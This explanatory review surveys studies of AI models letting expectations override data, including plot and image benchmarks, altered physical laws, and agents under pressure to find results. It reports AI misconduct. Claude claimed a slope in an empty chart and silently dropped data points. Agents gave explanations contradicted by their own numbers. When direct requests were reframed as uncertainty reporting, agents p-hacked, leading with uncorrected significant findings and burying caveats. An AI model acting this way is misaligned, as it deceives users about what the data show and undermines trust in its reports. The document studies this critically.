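Claude Opus 4.8 also passed 50%. Scores on suggestive and neutral names were high for all the recent models that Couch and Altman show.

Couch and Altman don't explain the improvement. Size alone can't be the reason, because Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model from Google, scored above GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which held the record before June, belongs to Google's cheaper and faster line.

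The newest models have no published score in this series. In its August newsletter, Posit (2026) recommends the Gemini Flash models for reading plots and judges Claude Sonnet 5 better at it than GPT-5.6 Terra. However, it calls its general comparison of model families "entirely vibes-based" and gives no new bluffbench results.

### How much the scores can bear

With 33 answers each, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 56% to 85% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% to 80% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Fable's two extra correct answers don't show that it reads plots better. The true intervals are wider, because the 33 answers come from only 11 datasets and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The rise from 9% to about 70% is still far too large to be chance.

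Fable's score also includes answers from another model. Anthropic runs classifiers on requests to Fable 5, and when one detects a sensitive subject such as biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Couch and Altman report that this happened in almost all of the cases counted as Fable's failures, so Fable was close to perfect on the cases it answered itself. The same policy distorted other tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when the testing firm Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of passing them to Opus.

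Couch and Altman acknowledge that the setting is artificial. The model gets no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer supplies), and the request for a plot comes in the first message. A working agent may have tens of thousands of tokens of instructions and make its plots hundreds of turns into a conversation. Few real users alter mtcars, and one who did would probably say so, which Couch and Altman expect would help.

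In bluffbench, the model's only tool makes plots. An agent that can run any code can also print the correlation, so a low score doesn't mean the same model would put the wrong coefficient in a results table.

The training data of newer models may include the test cases or articles about them, since both are public. A model that recognizes the altered mtcars as a known trick could answer correctly without being more faithful to other data. Couch and Altman raised this concern in June. It became less pressing in July, when Posit introduced a successor, bluffbench2, and reported that the original kind of trick largely fails to mislead current models, even in longer and more realistic sessions.

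Posit also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells an agent, Posit Assistant, and reports that the agent's harness scores higher on bluffbench than the minimal one. The gain appeared for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but not for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The comparison covers only the 13 cases with suggestive names, and the harness's prompting is not open source, so outsiders can't easily tell which part helps. Couch and Altman also say the harness does better than another popular coding agent, which they don't name. The low scores suit the company too, because they support its decision to make an agent that stops often and shows its work. None of this makes the results wrong, and anyone can rerun the basic test, whose code and transcripts are public. The claim about the harness most needs an independent check.

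### Five-legged dogs

The same error occurs with photographs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of familiar things. They added a fifth leg to dogs and other mammals, a third leg to birds, and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to count the legs or stripes.

All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 2% on the animals with an extra leg and 17% across all seven kinds of images, which also included flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Of all their answers, 76% were the ones that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge. That high share is evidence that the models substituted the expected answer for what the picture showed. Thin legs are hard to count, but counting errors alone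 would not produce the normal number so regularly.

The researchers also looked for the leg count inside the models. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into numbers for the language part, and it got the count right 95% of the time. So the information about the extra leg had reached the language model and was lost afterwards, much as the main model in bluffbench discarded a correct description.

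Familiar surroundings prompted models to give the expected answer, as column names do in data. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, leaving the logo without the shoe, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of expected answers fell from 76% to 35%. Printing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Expectations could also come from the image itself. In a grid where every cell but one followed a pattern, 43% of the counts for the odd cell matched the count that fit the pattern.

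As with plots, telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image raised accuracy only slightly. Showing them examples of animals with extra legs did not help at all, and some replies expressed doubt about the examples. Tools for cropping and enlarging the picture raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23% to 25%, mainly because the model used them on just 30% of the questions.

People working under a time limit scored between 45% and 96%, so the images are not trivial to read. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did about as badly as the five main models. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well have improved on these images, as they have on bluffbench.

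### Published charts with new data

In both tests, the researchers chose cases where the expectation would be strong. Ordinary charts offer a milder test. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used 440 questions about published charts from three benchmarks. A model converted each chart into data and plotting code, and people checked the difficult cases. The code then drew ten new versions with different data, and a program computed the new correct answers. A model that reads the chart should change its answer when the data change.

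Jiang and colleagues first redrew each chart with its original data, which left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. With new data, the average accuracy of nine proprietary models on ChartMuseum, the benchmark with the largest drop, fell from 57% to 45%. The next table shows what happened on the altered versions, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart.

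| Benchmark and models | Correct new answer | Old answer repeated | Different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, proprietary | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| ChartQA, open | 85.1% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| CharXiv, proprietary | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| CharXiv, open | 47.3% | 14.9% | 37.8% |
| ChartMuseum, proprietary | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |
| ChartMuseum, open | 41.0% | 15.8% | 43.2% |

Only a repeated answer can be a case of substitution, and repeats are a minority of the errors. On ChartMuseum, they make up 22% of the proprietary models' errors. Some of those must be coincidences, because a model that answers a question with four possible answers wrongly has a fair chance of giving the old answer by chance.

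There is some evidence that when a model repeats its original answer for an altered chart, it may be drawing on the original chart. Jiang and colleagues had a language model score, from 0 to 100, how far the explanation for an altered chart reused claims about the original. The averages were 86 to 89 for repeated answers and 58 to 66 for other wrong answers. In one example, a chart shows the ages at which people take up and give up various activities, and the question asks which "time waster" lasts longest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Watching TV" for both the original and the altered chart, and its description of the altered chart fitted the original better. Memorization of the original chart could explain this, but the researchers point out that simply misreading two similar pictures could too.

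The results probably differ from bluffbench's because the models' expectations were weaker. New values in an unfamiliar chart don't contradict any strong expectation, so most errors are simple misreadings. Similarly, in the tests with invented Wikipedia introductions, unfamiliar content made models reason worse but rarely made them recite the original facts. For someone using a model to read ordinary business charts, misreading is a bigger concern than substitution, at least until a chart shows something surprising.

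### A slope in an empty chart

A model can also describe a plot that contains nothing. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people without training in visualization who used ChatGPT to make and interpret charts about films and cars. They then gave the opening requests from all 60 sessions to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the default settings.

Claude often built interactive dashboards, and some of them failed to display their data. In one session, Claude wrote below an empty chart that "the strong downward slope you see" showed that more powerful engines have worse fuel economy.

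This is a single case, and it differs from bluffbench in two ways. The cars data were unaltered, so the relationship Claude described was presumably real. Claude may also have written the sentence without looking at the finished chart. Its statement about what the user could see was false, and that kind of statement would have been the same if the data had sloped upward.

Weaker versions of the problem were more common. For the same 60 requests, ChatGPT made 12 statements that its charts could not support, Claude made 13 and Gemini made 4. Claude also sometimes left out data points without telling the user, including cars listed with zero horsepower. Leaving out such cars from the altered car file would hide the clearest sign of its error. The users were unlikely to catch these problems, since they tried to verify the data only three times in their 60 sessions with ChatGPT.

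### People's expectations about charts

In their talk, Couch and Altman say that people, unlike models, would notice a counterintuitive plot and look into it. They expect a human data scientist to score near 100% on bluffbench, but they don't report testing any. An experiment on human readers suggests that people are less even-handed than Couch and Altman expect, although they make a different kind of error.

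Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization*, made scatterplots that contained both a trend and separate clusters. They kept nine plots for which ten pilot participants had split evenly, with five choosing the trend as the main feature and five the clusters. They then labelled the same plots with different pairs of variable names. Some pairs suggest a strong causal link, such as study time and grades, and others almost none, such as the journey to school and grades. Sixty people described the plots online and ten more in person.

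When at least one pair of variable names suggested a strong link, 89% of the main observations were about the trend, even though the pilot readers had been evenly split. When the strong link involved the colors of the points instead of the horizontal axis, attention shifted to the clusters. For example, in a plot of grades against coffee consumption, with points colored by weekday alcohol drinking, 12 of 20 people mentioned the clusters first. Weak links produced more varied and tentative descriptions.

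These readers chose between two patterns that were both in the plot, so nobody had to report anything false. The models that failed bluffbench reported the reverse of the plotted slope. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided plots with one dominant pattern because they expected most people to read those the same way. When a pattern conflicted with what people believed, they typically acknowledged it and then explained it away by citing a missing variable or a biased sample. Explaining it away can also be a mistake, but the surprising pattern stays in the report, where someone else can examine it.

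## Explanations and laws that the agent's own numbers contradict

An analyst usually has to explain a pattern after describing it, and an agent can get the explanation wrong even if every number in its report is right. The experiments with text suggested that expectations would interfere more with interpretation than with calculation. Most of the evidence on explanations comes from simulated physics, because whoever writes a simulation knows which law produced the data.

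### Textbook laws and altered ones

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, September 2026) introduced Synthetic Universes, a benchmark of paired simulated worlds. One world in each pair follows a textbook law, and its twin follows a similar law. For example, gravity weakens with the square of distance in one world and with distance to the power 2.3 in its twin. The agent gets a table of observations with neutral variable names and must report the law as an equation. The prompt never mentions gravity. Since the two worlds differ only in the law, comparing success rates between them should show how much expecting the textbook law affects the agent's answers.

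Chauhan describes what an ideal analyst would do by writing Bayes' rule with logarithms. If F is the familiar law, T the altered one and D the data, then

log [P(T | D) / P(F | D)] = log [P(D | T) / P(D | F)] + log [P(T) / P(F)].

The first term on the right is the strength of the evidence for the altered law. The second is the log prior odds, which are negative if the analyst expects the familiar law. The analyst should switch to the altered law when the sum is positive. Suppose the familiar law seems 1,000 times more likely at the start, so the second term is −6.9. If each independent observation adds 0.1 to the first term on average, 70 observations would outweigh it. The prior term stays the same as data accumulate, so a long enough series should outweigh any initial expectation short of certainty, provided the two laws predict different observations.

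The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Python and standard scientific software. The paper doesn't name the model version. Chauhan graded each reported equation on prediction and recovery. To pass on prediction, an equation had to forecast both the continuation of the observed motion and a motion from a new starting point, with a scaled error of at most 0.10. To pass on recovery, it had to have the same form as the law that generated the data. The table shows the results for the altered worlds.

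| World | Alteration | Predicted well | Recovered the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Exponent 1.3 instead of 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | Exponent 2.3 instead of 2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Exponent 1.6 instead of 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Extra term that grows with the angle | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two other types | Design under review | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

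Only two of the 20 trials passed both tests. The gravity results are the most encouraging, because four of five agents gave up the inverse-square law, one of the best-known laws in physics. One of them noticed that the orbit slowly rotated, which doesn't happen under that law, and used the rotation to estimate an exponent of 2.30. The gravity equations mostly failed on prediction, probably because small errors in the coefficients add up over several orbits.

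The study does not measure an effect of expectation. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials when the paper was submitted. Half of the 60 were to be in textbook worlds, but only two of those were complete. Both passed, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 34% to 100%. Agents may also have failed in the altered worlds because fractional exponents are hard to find, or because the observations could not distinguish the two laws. Chauhan had not finished checking the second possibility.

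### When the simpler law is the better choice

In one drag trial, the agent fitted the exponent freely and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It then reported the familiar linear law, with an exponent of 1, saying it was simpler. The linear equation passed both prediction tests, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084. Drag slows everything down, so motions under different drag laws tend to end up looking alike.

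Preferring a simpler law is often sound statistics. A formula with an additional free parameter always fits the observed data at least as well, even if the parameter captures only noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Chauhan uses in the unfinished check, corrects for this. For N observations, a mean squared error E and k fitted parameters, it is essentially

BIC = N ln E + k ln N,

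and the lower value wins. A drag law with a free exponent has one more parameter than the linear law, so it wins only if

N ln(E_linear / E_free) > ln N.

With 20 observations, the linear law's squared error would have to be at least 16% larger than the other law's, while with 100, 5% would be enough. If the difference is smaller, an agent that reports the linear law is following the evidence. The paper gives neither the two errors nor a margin of error for the 1.54, so readers can't tell whether this agent's choice was justified.

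A preference for fewer parameters, even if justified, doesn't explain why the exponent should be 1. Under the criterion, an exponent fixed before the analyst sees the data saves a parameter whether it is 1 or 1.5. Analysts choose 1 because they know the linear law or like whole numbers, and both are expectations. In this trial the simple law was also the familiar one, so the trial can't show whether the agent chose it for its simplicity or its familiarity.

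The choice also depends on what the law is for. The linear law is good enough to forecast motion at similar speeds. But if the two laws agree at one speed, the linear law gives 25% of the true drag at ten times that speed (10/10^1.6). A faithful report could still recommend the linear law if it stated that the best-fitting exponent was 1.54 and explained why the agent did not use it.

### Larger tests of altered laws

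Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on many more altered laws in *NewtonBench*. They changed 12 physical laws in 108 ways, for instance by changing an exponent from 2 to 3, and placed each altered law in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. The agent designs its own experiments, choosing inputs such as two masses and a distance and receiving the resulting force, and eventually submits a formula. In the harder settings, the law is part of a larger system whose other equations the agent knows.

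GPT-5 did best, finding 72.9% of the laws. It found 83% of the most heavily altered laws when they stood alone and 30% when they were part of a complex system. The laws were equally unfamiliar in both settings, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop. The scoring also doesn't show how many failures came from submitting the textbook law rather than some other wrong formula.

Access to Python raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 5% to 16% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 48% to 38% and GPT-5's from 73% to 70%. GPT-4.1 used code mostly for arithmetic, while GPT-5-mini, which also did worse with code, used 69% of its code to fit formulas to data. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models find a formula that fits well enough and stop looking for a better one, although they note that their evidence is only correlational. If they are right, a wrong law can look well supported because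 running code made the numbers behind it reliable.

Measurement noise of just 0.0001, the lowest level tested, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13% to 15%. Most real data are far noisier. In the log-odds formula, noise reduces what each observation adds to the evidence, so an ideal analyst would also rely more on expectations when data are noisy. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran NewtonBench with newer Gemini models in November 2026, but without noise.

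Newer models still struggle with such tasks. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven frontier models simulated worlds with altered laws of motion and asked for an explanation and working code. The strongest agents passed only half of the worlds, and they consistently failed when the motion depended on hidden structure.

### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can also choose a method that works and give a false account of why it works. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and studies it in a simulation of a light sensor buried in ice. Muons and electrons pass the sensor at distances of 10 to 25 meters, and the agent has to determine whether it can tell the two particles apart from the light's arrival times.

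The share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first is a good measure for telling muons from electrons. It is higher for muons because light from a short stretch of the muon's straight track arrives at almost the same time. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The standard deviation of the arrival times is a less reliable measure, because it is larger for muons at 20 and 25 meters but nearly the same for both particles at 10 meters.

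Eulig ran 28 episodes under four prompts, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. An episode counted as this kind of failure if the agent's own data supported its result, but its explanation contradicted those data or claimed more than the tested distances could support.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Research question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
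| Required five-step process, including a challenge to the conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Good measure defined and explained | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background section with a false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The agent explained its final measure in 21 of the 28 episodes. In a third of those 21, its own numbers contradicted the explanation.

The false claim in the last prompt was that electrons produce the larger share of early light. All five Claude agents computed the share, found it about twice as high for muons at 10 and 20 meters, and rejected the claim. One of them (episode 19) then chose the standard deviation as the best measure, explaining that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the arrival times by 10 to 15 nanoseconds. By that explanation, muons and electrons should differ most at 10 meters, but the agent's table gave spreads of 6.73 nanoseconds for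 muons and 6.52 for electrons at that distance. The agent also dismissed the share of early light as inconsistent, though its table showed muons ahead at all three distances.

This agent tested the claim in the prompt but not its own explanation. A likely reason is that the prompt supplied a specific statement to compare with the data, whereas nothing led the agent to go back to its tables after writing the explanation.

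The three failures with the open question are less clear-cut. Those agents measured the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's own time range. At 10 meters this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that a compact shower produces a sharper start. But only 17% of the electrons' photons arrived within the first nanosecond, compared with 37% of the muons'. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones stretched the time range and left most of the others in its first quarter. The agents never computed the one-nanosecond share, so the contradiction in their data didn't appear in their tables. A careful person could make the same mistake, while the agent in episode 19 could have caught its error by rereading its table.

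The wrong explanations all sound like textbook physics. In six of the seven, the muon's track spreads its light out or the electron's compact shower keeps its light together. In the seventh, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shower instead broadens the electron's signal. Six of the 20 Claude agents described the electron's light as a burst of a few nanoseconds, although their own data at larger distances showed about 10 nanoseconds. This is consistent with the agents repeating what they had learned in training, but Eulig did not test the same task with the familiar physics disguised, and was the only person who classified the episodes.

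### Testing a claim again under changed conditions

Eulig proposes a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer.

1. Find the explanation in the agent's report.
2. Work out what it predicts under conditions that the agent did not use to support it, such as which particle should have the larger spread at another distance.
3. Look up the data for those conditions, or run the simulation once more.
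4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone relies on it.

Under the five-step prompt, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that electrons produce a broader spread than muons at every distance. The electron spread was broader at 10 meters (5.68 versus 4.73 nanoseconds), but the muon spread was broader at 20 meters (10.25 versus 9.10) and at 25 meters (8.84 versus 6.61). The agent already had all of these numbers, so it could have checked the claim with almost no extra work.

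The check flagged four of the seven failures. The three with the open question needed a second check, which recomputes a measure already known to be good, so it can't help with new discoveries. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so the fact that they caught all seven is weak evidence of how many new failures they would catch.

A test of direction alone would have passed episode 19, since 6.73 is larger than 6.52. The explanation fails only because it also predicted a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Testing direction against a single run would also flag a correct claim by chance roughly one time in five. Muons have the larger spread when all the runs are combined, but with 50 events per run, electrons had the larger spread in 5 of 26 runs at 25 meters.

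Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar problem under the prompt with the false claim. It said that muons have the broader spread, but in its own run at 25 meters their spread was narrower, 8.04 against 8.89. The combined data support the agent's claim that muons have the broader spread. Eulig still counts the episode as a failure, because the agent saw the reversal, attributed it to scattering, and kept calling the measure robust. Using more events, or comparing the difference with its margin of error, would make the check fairer.

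Passing the check doesn't prove an explanation right, since a wrong one may predict correctly in every case anyone tests. Analysts of ordinary datasets also can't usually generate new data, although they can set aside a year or a region for testing. Exposing the error in the altered car file would require data from outside it, because the faulty line of code changed every row. The claim that fuel economy rises with horsepower would hold even in a set-aside group, such as the four-cylinder cars.

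### Keeping to a plan that the data contradict

Agents may also fail to revise their expectations about how a dataset is organized. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) summarizes Shreya Shankar's talk presenting the Data Agent Benchmark. According to this summary, agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 104 questions about 17 deliberately messy datasets. Each dataset is spread over at least two databases, often with mismatched identifiers or key values embedded in text. The best agent, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. About 90% of the wrong answers came from a faulty plan or faulty code, and few came from choosing the wrong data. Ma and colleagues don't separately count plans that an agent kept despite contrary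 data, and Husain gives no rate, so how often this happens is unknown.

An earlier round of the benchmark, for example, tested five older models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some questions about patents required extracting dates written in many styles, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". Every agent tried fixed text patterns, which failed. No agent switched to a better method, and none answered any of the patent questions correctly in 50 attempts per question. The agents had assumed that the dates followed a regular format, an assumption that had little to do with textbook knowledge, and they kept relying on it after the text contradicted it.

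In another case from that round, a search for male cancer patients used the pattern "MALE", which also matched "FEMALE". Here an expectation about the result would have helped, because the count of supposed men among the breast cancer patients would have looked implausibly high.

The benchmark would not detect a false explanation, since its grading scripts check only whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the response.

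## When the prompt tells the model what to find

Users bring expectations to an analysis too. Someone who uploads the altered car file may write that powerful cars should burn more fuel, or ask for a finding that will impress a client. The false claim about electrons in the light-sensor prompts was an expectation of this kind, and the Claude agents checked and rejected it. Pressure to complete a task is different because it doesn't favor one finding over another.

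An experiment has to vary the user's expectation and the model's own separately to show which one caused an error. Suppose the user says that fuel economy should fall as horsepower rises, and the model reports that it does. The model may have deferred to the user, or it might have written the same thing without the remark. If the column names are neutral and an error appears only when the user states a belief, the remark probably caused it. To isolate the model's own expectation, bluffbench keeps the real names and leaves out the remark.

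Such comparisons also need a neutral prompt and many runs, because agents' results vary even when the prompt doesn't favor a particular finding. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-trading data and the same six hypotheses. The agents' results differed substantially, partly because they chose different measures. A single neutral run and a single pressured run could differ for the same reason.

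### Telling the agent what to believe

Human analysts tend to favor conclusions that match their own views. In a study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. A later reanalysis linked the teams' views on immigration to the statistical models they chose and the conclusions they reported.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent ran 20 times under each of three prompts. The first was neutral. The second told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The third, which they call confirmatory, asked the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs concluded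 that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Stating a belief in the prompt changed the results very little. The average estimated effect moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the belief. Human teams opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, and those with neutral views averaged −0.001. The small increases in supportive conclusions could easily have arisen by chance in 20 runs.

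Alizadeh and colleagues also report that the belief changed the mix of methods the agents used. For example, Claude included Italy 37.5 percentage points more often. But they compared 193 such decisions, and with 20 runs per prompt, a few differences of that size would appear by chance. None of the differences was statistically detectable on its own, and the changes in the two agents were uncorrelated. The changes may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

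Earlier agents seem to have been easier to steer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used agents to reproduce the variation among human analysts. For the immigration question, they gave the agents personas with views for or against immigration. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran that experiment with three models in *Inference After Coding Agents*. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one, close to the original results. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

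### Asking for support

The confirmatory prompt had a much larger effect on Claude's conclusions than on its estimates. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, while the share of supportive conclusions rose from 10% to 90%. This is why the paper's subtitle describes the agents as "empirically consistent" and "interpretively vulnerable".

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. Each agent wrote a plan before analyzing the data, and some plans stated what would count as support, such as at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. A conclusion based on such a rule can be recomputed like any other statistic. Claude included a rule in 11 of 20 plans with the neutral prompt and 8 of 20 with the confirmatory prompt. In at least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, Claude concluded that the hypothesis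 was supported.

The counts don't fit this explanation very well. Under the neutral prompt, both supportive conclusions came from runs without a rule, so none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Under the confirmatory prompt, 18 runs found support, which must have included at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule. Conclusions therefore changed about as much in runs with a rule as in runs without one. Some agents wrote easier rules or ignored stricter ones. One counted the hypothesis as supported because 16 of 18 effects were in the right direction, and another chose a loose count over the non-significant test that its own plan required.

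The estimates may also have moved more than the subtitle suggests. The rise from 18.7% to 26.0% could be chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a real change of that size. For Codex, the share of significantly positive estimates, which contradict the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices. But dropping contrary results is one way to follow such an instruction, so it seems at least as plausible that the instruction did steer them.

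It is also unclear which request Claude complied with. The results section describes the prompt as a request to select supportive findings, but the methods section describes it as a more innocent request to audit an earlier null result. If the first description is right, Claude did roughly what the user asked. Its fault would then be presenting the selected results as a verdict on the hypothesis without making clear that they were selected.

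### Asking for significance

A user may want a statistically significant result and not care about its direction. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, which a single planned test produces 5% of the time when there is no effect. P-hacking is running many analyses and reporting the one with the lowest p-value.

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher and colleagues, February 2026) tested both agents on four published political science datasets with null or near-null results, using two ways of framing the research and four levels of pressure. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts and even when the prompt directly asked for significant results, which the agents refused as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described searching through alternative analyses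 as a way to report uncertainty, the agents searched systematically and reported inflated results. The inflation was larger where the research design left the analyst more choices.

The refusals therefore seem to depend on the agents recognizing that a request is improper. Reporting the whole range of defensible analyses is honest and good practice. When a request used the language of good practice, the agents apparently did not recognize that picking one end of the range was misconduct.

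Much milder requests also produce selection. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment program in which the program had no effect on anything. Each had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked agents for one compelling and defensible finding to motivate a team's next study. The prompt encouraged the agents to explore and also to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. The agents reported a significant effect this often:

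| Model (November 2026) | Runs reporting a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

A simple calculation shows how much searching these rates imply. If an agent runs k independent tests on data with no effects and reports the smallest p-value, the chance that it is significant is

1 − 0.95^k.

With 18 tests, one for each outcome and date, the chance is 60%. Reaching 98% takes about 76 tests. Real outcomes are correlated, so reaching either level would take more tests than this. The agents could also choose subgroups and control variables, and for the three models other than Luna, the median number of tests reported was between 312 and 378.

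Somewhere in the report, those three models nearly always corrected their significant findings for the number of tests, but the single p-value they returned as their finding was never the corrected one. Across the four models, the report's opening gave a corrected value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings. Between 31% and 85% of openings, depending on the model, gave no concrete reason for doubt. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would usually have believed in an effect that did not exist.

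The request for a strong result influenced GPT-6-Luna more than the user's politics did. In another test, the user was a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted the most compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna ran regressions for six attitudes to welfare, got negative estimates for all of them, and led with the clearest. It reported that support for government help to the unemployed was 4.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when the share of immigrants was 10 percentage points higher. Luna led with this analysis in 13 of 20 runs, and in 11 of 20 when the user opposed immigration. Gunsilius and colleagues then reran Luna on subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 reruns where the p-value was at least as low as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it was higher.

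They also ran a test close to the controlled comparison described above. They gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's famous 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food employment, and asked for the most statistically compelling result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the smallest p-value and was no more likely to choose an analysis when its result looked favorable. It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, so it might have been repeating a specification it remembered. But when the researchers disguised the names, dates and scales and kept the request the same, Claude still showed no detectable selection. Memory of the study therefore probably doesn't explain its restraint. Yet the same model reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so its restraint in one test doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in another.

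### Harsh and hopeful readings of the same numbers

In these experiments, the agents chose what to calculate. Balani and Panda removed that choice by giving a model finished statistics and asking it to interpret them. They wrote four summaries of an invented experiment. One showed a clear effect. Another showed an apparent effect that was explained by a confound, the length of the responses. The third showed no effect in a study large enough to detect one (a well-powered null), and the fourth showed no effect in a study too small to settle the question.

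Each summary came with an instruction to give a balanced reading, an honest one, a harsh one that looked only for weaknesses, or a hopeful one that searched for any sign of significance. There were 30 responses for each combination, 480 in total. A language model then judged each response against the correct interpretation. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of responses with a wrong conclusion, and the second is the percentage coded as having only a distorted tone.

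| Data | Balanced | Honest | Hopeful | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Confounded | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| Well-powered null | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| Underpowered null | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

Balani and Panda emphasize two conditions. Harsh instructions led the model to doubt a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. Hopeful instructions on the underpowered study led to a wrong conclusion in all 30, but usually not the one the user seemed to want. Most of these responses called the result a clean null instead of claiming an effect. The small study couldn't support that conclusion, since its confidence interval for one main measure was about 20 times as wide as the well-powered study's.

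According to the paper, these two cells contain nearly all the wrong conclusions, but by the percentages in its table they hold 59 of 88. The abstract omits another 21, which come from harsh instructions on the underpowered study. Harsh instructions therefore caused more wrong conclusions (52) than hopeful instructions did (31).

The model drew no wrong conclusions from the confounded data, but it only had to repeat the summary's statement that the effect had failed its robustness check. An analyst with raw data would have to think of the confound and test for it. Harsh instructions also favour the correct answer here, because they ask for weaknesses such as confounds. The hopeful condition is therefore the real test, and the model stuck to the stated confound in all 30 responses there.

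Several features of the design limit what we can conclude from the percentages. Each data pattern had a single fixed summary, so all 480 responses are about just four summaries, and another clear effect might have held up better under harsh criticism. The harsh instructions also forbade giving the results the benefit of the doubt, so a one-sided critique was what the user had asked for. One weakness the model cited, that the same model had graded the experiment's outputs, would be a fair criticism of a real study. Citing it is an error only when the response goes on to conclude that a strong and consistent effect is probably not real.

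The judging is also uncertain. Balani and Panda name neither the model they tested nor the judge, and they report no comparison with human judges. The distinction between a "credible null" and an inconclusive one is subtle, and all 30 errors in one cell depend on it. The codes for conclusion and tone also overlap. A "tone-only" shift is supposed to leave the conclusion correct, yet with harsh instructions on the clear effect, the judge gave 97% of responses one code and 100% the other. The tone figures are easiest to interpret where the conclusions were right. For the well-powered null, hopeful instructions distorted the tone of 90% of responses but produced no wrong conclusions.

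### Advice that happens to be wrong

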